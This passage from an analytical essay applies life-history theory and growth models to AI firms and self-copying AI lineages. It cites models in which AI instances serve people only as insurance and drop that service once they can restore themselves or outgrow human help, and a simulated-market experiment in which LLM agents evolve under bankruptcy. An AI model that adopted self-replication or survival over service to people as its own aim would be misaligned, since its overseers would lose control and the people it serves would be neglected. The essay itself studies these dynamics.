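| Firm | Growth in a year without an attack | Capital lost in an attack | Long-run yearly growth |
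|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity only | 20% | 90% | −5% |
| Some security | 17% | 20% | 14% |
| Some security and some luxuries | 15% | 20% | 12% |

The first firm grows fastest in nine years out of ten, but eventually shrinks to nothing. The second reinvests everything, in the broad sense, and beats both of the others. If it suffers the same attacks as the third, it will be 5.6 times as rich as the third after a century. Life-history theory therefore counts against firms that expand as fast as they can, but it gives no reason to expect firms that consume to keep up with firms that reinvest everything.

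### How software differs from an animal

Some of the trade-offs that restrain animals are weaker for software. An animal has to build each of its young from food, while an AI system can copy its software using almost no resources. But the copy needs hardware to run. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of a server with eight AI chips at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. A firm can't spend that money on a server and also keep it in reserve, so it still has to choose between growth and safety.

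Cheap copying weakens the case for protecting any one copy. In Charnov and Schaffer's solution to Cole's paradox, a perennial plant that is 16 times as likely as a seedling to survive the year is worth 16 seedlings. A new copy of a program is as capable as the original and about as likely to last, so the original is worth only one new copy. A firm that loses a copy therefore loses no more than the cost of running another.

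Backups have a similar effect. A firm can store its software and records cheaply and recover them even if every machine is destroyed. Backups are a little like dormant bacteria, which survive antibiotics while barely slowing their population's growth. But they can't bring back the machines or the customers who left in the meantime.

But hardware needs constant replacement. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. At that rate, if a firm bought no new chips, its chips would be worth about half their original value after two years and 17 percent after five.

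Firms also have no fixed lifespan, which removes one reason to stop accumulating and so strengthens the case for endless reinvestment. The annual plant in Cohen's model switches from growth to seeds only because the season will end, and an old animal may gain by putting everything into its last brood.

A firm can also convert its capital more easily than an animal can. A bird can't turn a chick back into muscle, but a firm can sell a server, rent it out or borrow against it. The firm can therefore manage with smaller reserves, as long as somebody is willing to buy, rent or lend. Few will be willing in a crisis that hits every firm at once, so that is when reserves are most valuable.

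Firms can crowd one another too, by competing for energy and land. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, think hard limits are a long way off. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But even a small role for land could prevent machines from sustaining growth by themselves. In one of their models, output eventually grows at a rate of

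rate of technological progress / land's share of income

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land receives 5 percent of income, growth settles at 20 percent a year. If technology stops improving, growth eventually stops.

Even when growth slows, a firm that consumes has less to spend on better machines or more land. But crowding can make consumption safer. If property rights are secure, a landowner can spend all the rent every year and still own the same land, much as an established tree keeps its place in a full forest. A thriftier rival can buy other land, but it can't take this piece unless the owner sells.

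### When all-out expansion wins

Diminishing returns and rising harm usually keep an animal's best effort below the maximum. Machines that build machines might not have this problem. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, twice as many machines produce twice as much, however many there already are. Economists call this constant returns to capital. If A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out, then

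growth rate = (share of output reinvested × A) − d

If A is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the results are:

| Share of output that goes into machines | Growth rate per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 20-fold |
| 80% | 0.30 | 400-fold |
| 100% | 0.40 | 3,000-fold |

Each extra percentage point reinvested adds as much growth as the one before, so the best share is 100 percent. In the earlier example of the golden rule of saving, where returns diminished, a family that saved everything ended up with four times as much capital as a family that saved half, and the gap then stopped growing. Here the gap is about 150-fold after 20 years and keeps widening. Life-history theory and the economists' model give the same answer in this case because returns don't diminish.

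It is uncertain whether an AI economy would have constant returns. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, predicts that as computing power expands, machines will take over all the work that is essential for growth, and output will then increase linearly with computing power and labor. A fixed supply of land or energy would eventually cause diminishing returns.

Even with constant returns, a firm should not always build as many machines as it can. If spending 6 percent of its output on maintenance cuts wear from 10 to 4 percent a year, its growth rate rises from 0.40 to 0.43. The formula also leaves out risk, which matters more for software than for most organisms because copies of software are so alike.

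### Copies that fail together

A single flaw, attack or power failure can hit every copy of an AI system at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a simple example in which each copy chooses one of two actions. In 80 percent of generations, only the copies that choose the first action can reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only those that choose the second can.

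Each copy has the best chance of reproducing if it makes the first choice. But if every member of a lineage (a family of copies that inherit the same behavior) does this, the lineage will die out in the first unfavorable generation. The lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies make the first choice and 20 percent the second, even though this lowers the average copy's chance of success from 80 percent to 68. If each successful copy leaves three copies, the lineage multiplies by about 1.8 per generation. Some desert plants solve the same problem by keeping some of their seeds dormant.

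*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI lineages that partly depend on people. Its basic unit is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of the AI. An instance can put all its income into making more copies, or spend a share c of it on a service to people. In each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage with probability p. After a failure, people help restore some of the instances and may favor those that provided the service.

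Here m is the number of new instances that an ordinary copier can pay for in a normal generation. After a failure, each instance leaves h_A successors without human help and another h_H if people help it. People help a server with probability s and a pure copier with probability 1 − s. They may also give rewards in normal times, worth a fraction B of m. On average, each instance leaves:

| Type of instance | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
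|---|---|---|
| Serves people | sh_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Only copies itself | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that serve people, and let r = 2s − 1, which measures how strongly human help favors them. The lineage's long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of its multiplier:

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c))]

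If normal rewards cover the cost of the service (rB ≥ c) and help is targeted at all, every instance should serve people. This is just ordinary trade. The more surprising result is that some service can pay even when B is zero. The best share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the service as insurance. The second is what pure copiers receive by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to restore itself. Both of these reduce the value of serving people.

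Suppose that a failure happens in 5 percent of generations, the service takes 10 percent of income, people identify the right instances 95 percent of the time, and the lineage can't restore itself. With m at 1.5 and h_H at 1, the formula gives a best share of about 45 percent:

| Share that serves people | Normal generation | After a failure | Ordinary average | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
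| None | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| 45% | 1.43 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| All | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The pure copiers have the highest average but the lowest long-run growth. After 100 generations with five failures, the mixed lineage is nearly 800 times as numerous, relative to its starting size. Giving up some copying to serve people is therefore an advantage, but only because people help the lineage in return when it needs it. This service counts as reinvestment here.

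### When the insurance stops paying

If people help all instances equally, the instances that serve people gain no advantage, however much their service benefits humanity, because pure copiers receive the same help. With the same figures, people must correctly identify the instances that serve them at least 74 percent of the time for any service to survive. If failures happen only once in 100 generations, the minimum is 92 percent.

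The result also fails if the lineage can restore itself cheaply. With 95 percent accuracy, the best share falls to zero once a lineage's own ability to restore its instances reaches 42 percent of what people provide. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages that have to pay for this ability. Each unit of income put into the service yields rh_H/c, or nine, units of restoration after a failure. If a unit put into private backups yields more than nine, the best lineage puts nothing into the service. It still spends 4.5 to 5 percent of its income on safety, about the same as before, but none of it goes to people.

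A lineage can also outgrow its helpers. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance can expect less help as the lineage grows. A lineage can keep growing without human help if

p log h_A + (1 − p) log m > 0

When this holds, the lineage eventually becomes so large that human help hardly matters, and selection eliminates the service for good. When the left side is negative, the lineage cannot grow without limit, and the service may disappear and return as failures shrink the lineage.

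The advantage of a mixed lineage also depends on instances choosing independently. If they all make the same choice in each generation, mixing the two strategies can't beat the better pure strategy. With the figures above, the better one is constant service, but it would be pure copying if failures were rare enough. Human help may also not last, because checking which instances deserve it takes effort, and people who don't check can enjoy the same benefits.

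Nobody has measured how often real AI lineages fail together or how selectively people would restore them, so the model shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Its main lesson for firms is that spending on other people can survive competition if it pays for itself. A service that brought nothing back would do no better than the third firm's luxuries.

### Bankruptcy in a simulated market

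All these arguments assume that competition would change how AI systems behave. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), using groups of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all ran the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

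Every answer earned a payment. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. A third group had no market, and the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
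| No market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these changes. Some of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewording alone, since accuracy also seemed to rise without a market. But the rewording can't explain the collapse in the second market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

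The experiment supports the premise that bankruptcy and copying can change AI agents without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that the greatest savers win, because the agents couldn't choose how much to save. Pilgrim and colleagues also found that selection on one trait can change another. In the second market, which didn't penalize wrong answers, agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Competition to reinvest could have similar side effects.

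### Expanding now and consuming later

An owner who values consumption can postpone it. A 2012 reply to Hanson describes two neighboring civilizations, one that wants only to spread and another that wants to create happy lives. The second can spread almost as fast as the first until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can, and only then use its resources to create those lives. Its seeds would need to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, or about a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

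Such a small disadvantage would matter in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. The instructions could also last much longer than a gene, because computers can compare several copies and correct errors.

Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who controlled a large part of the early frontier and were patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until the race was over, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The 2008 chapter had allowed for other goals behind the frontier. Selection would act only weakly against colonists far from the leading edge who occasionally kept a tiny share of their resources to stay where they were. Those who stayed could then fill the surrounding region and defend it, and their way of life might depend on fairly arbitrary habits.

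For firms, the reply is strongest if expansion ends and property is secure afterward. Suppose two firms earn the same return for 50 years, after which neither can grow further. If one spends 1 percent of its wealth on consumption each year and the other consumes nothing, the first will finish with 61 percent as much wealth as the other. If the first instead waits until growth has ended, it will have as much as the other and can then consume its income without losing what it owns.

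If growth never ends, there is no right time to start consuming. Whenever the patient firm starts spending 1 percent of its wealth a year, its wealth will halve relative to the rival's every 69 years, though it will still grow if the firm's return exceeds 1 percent.
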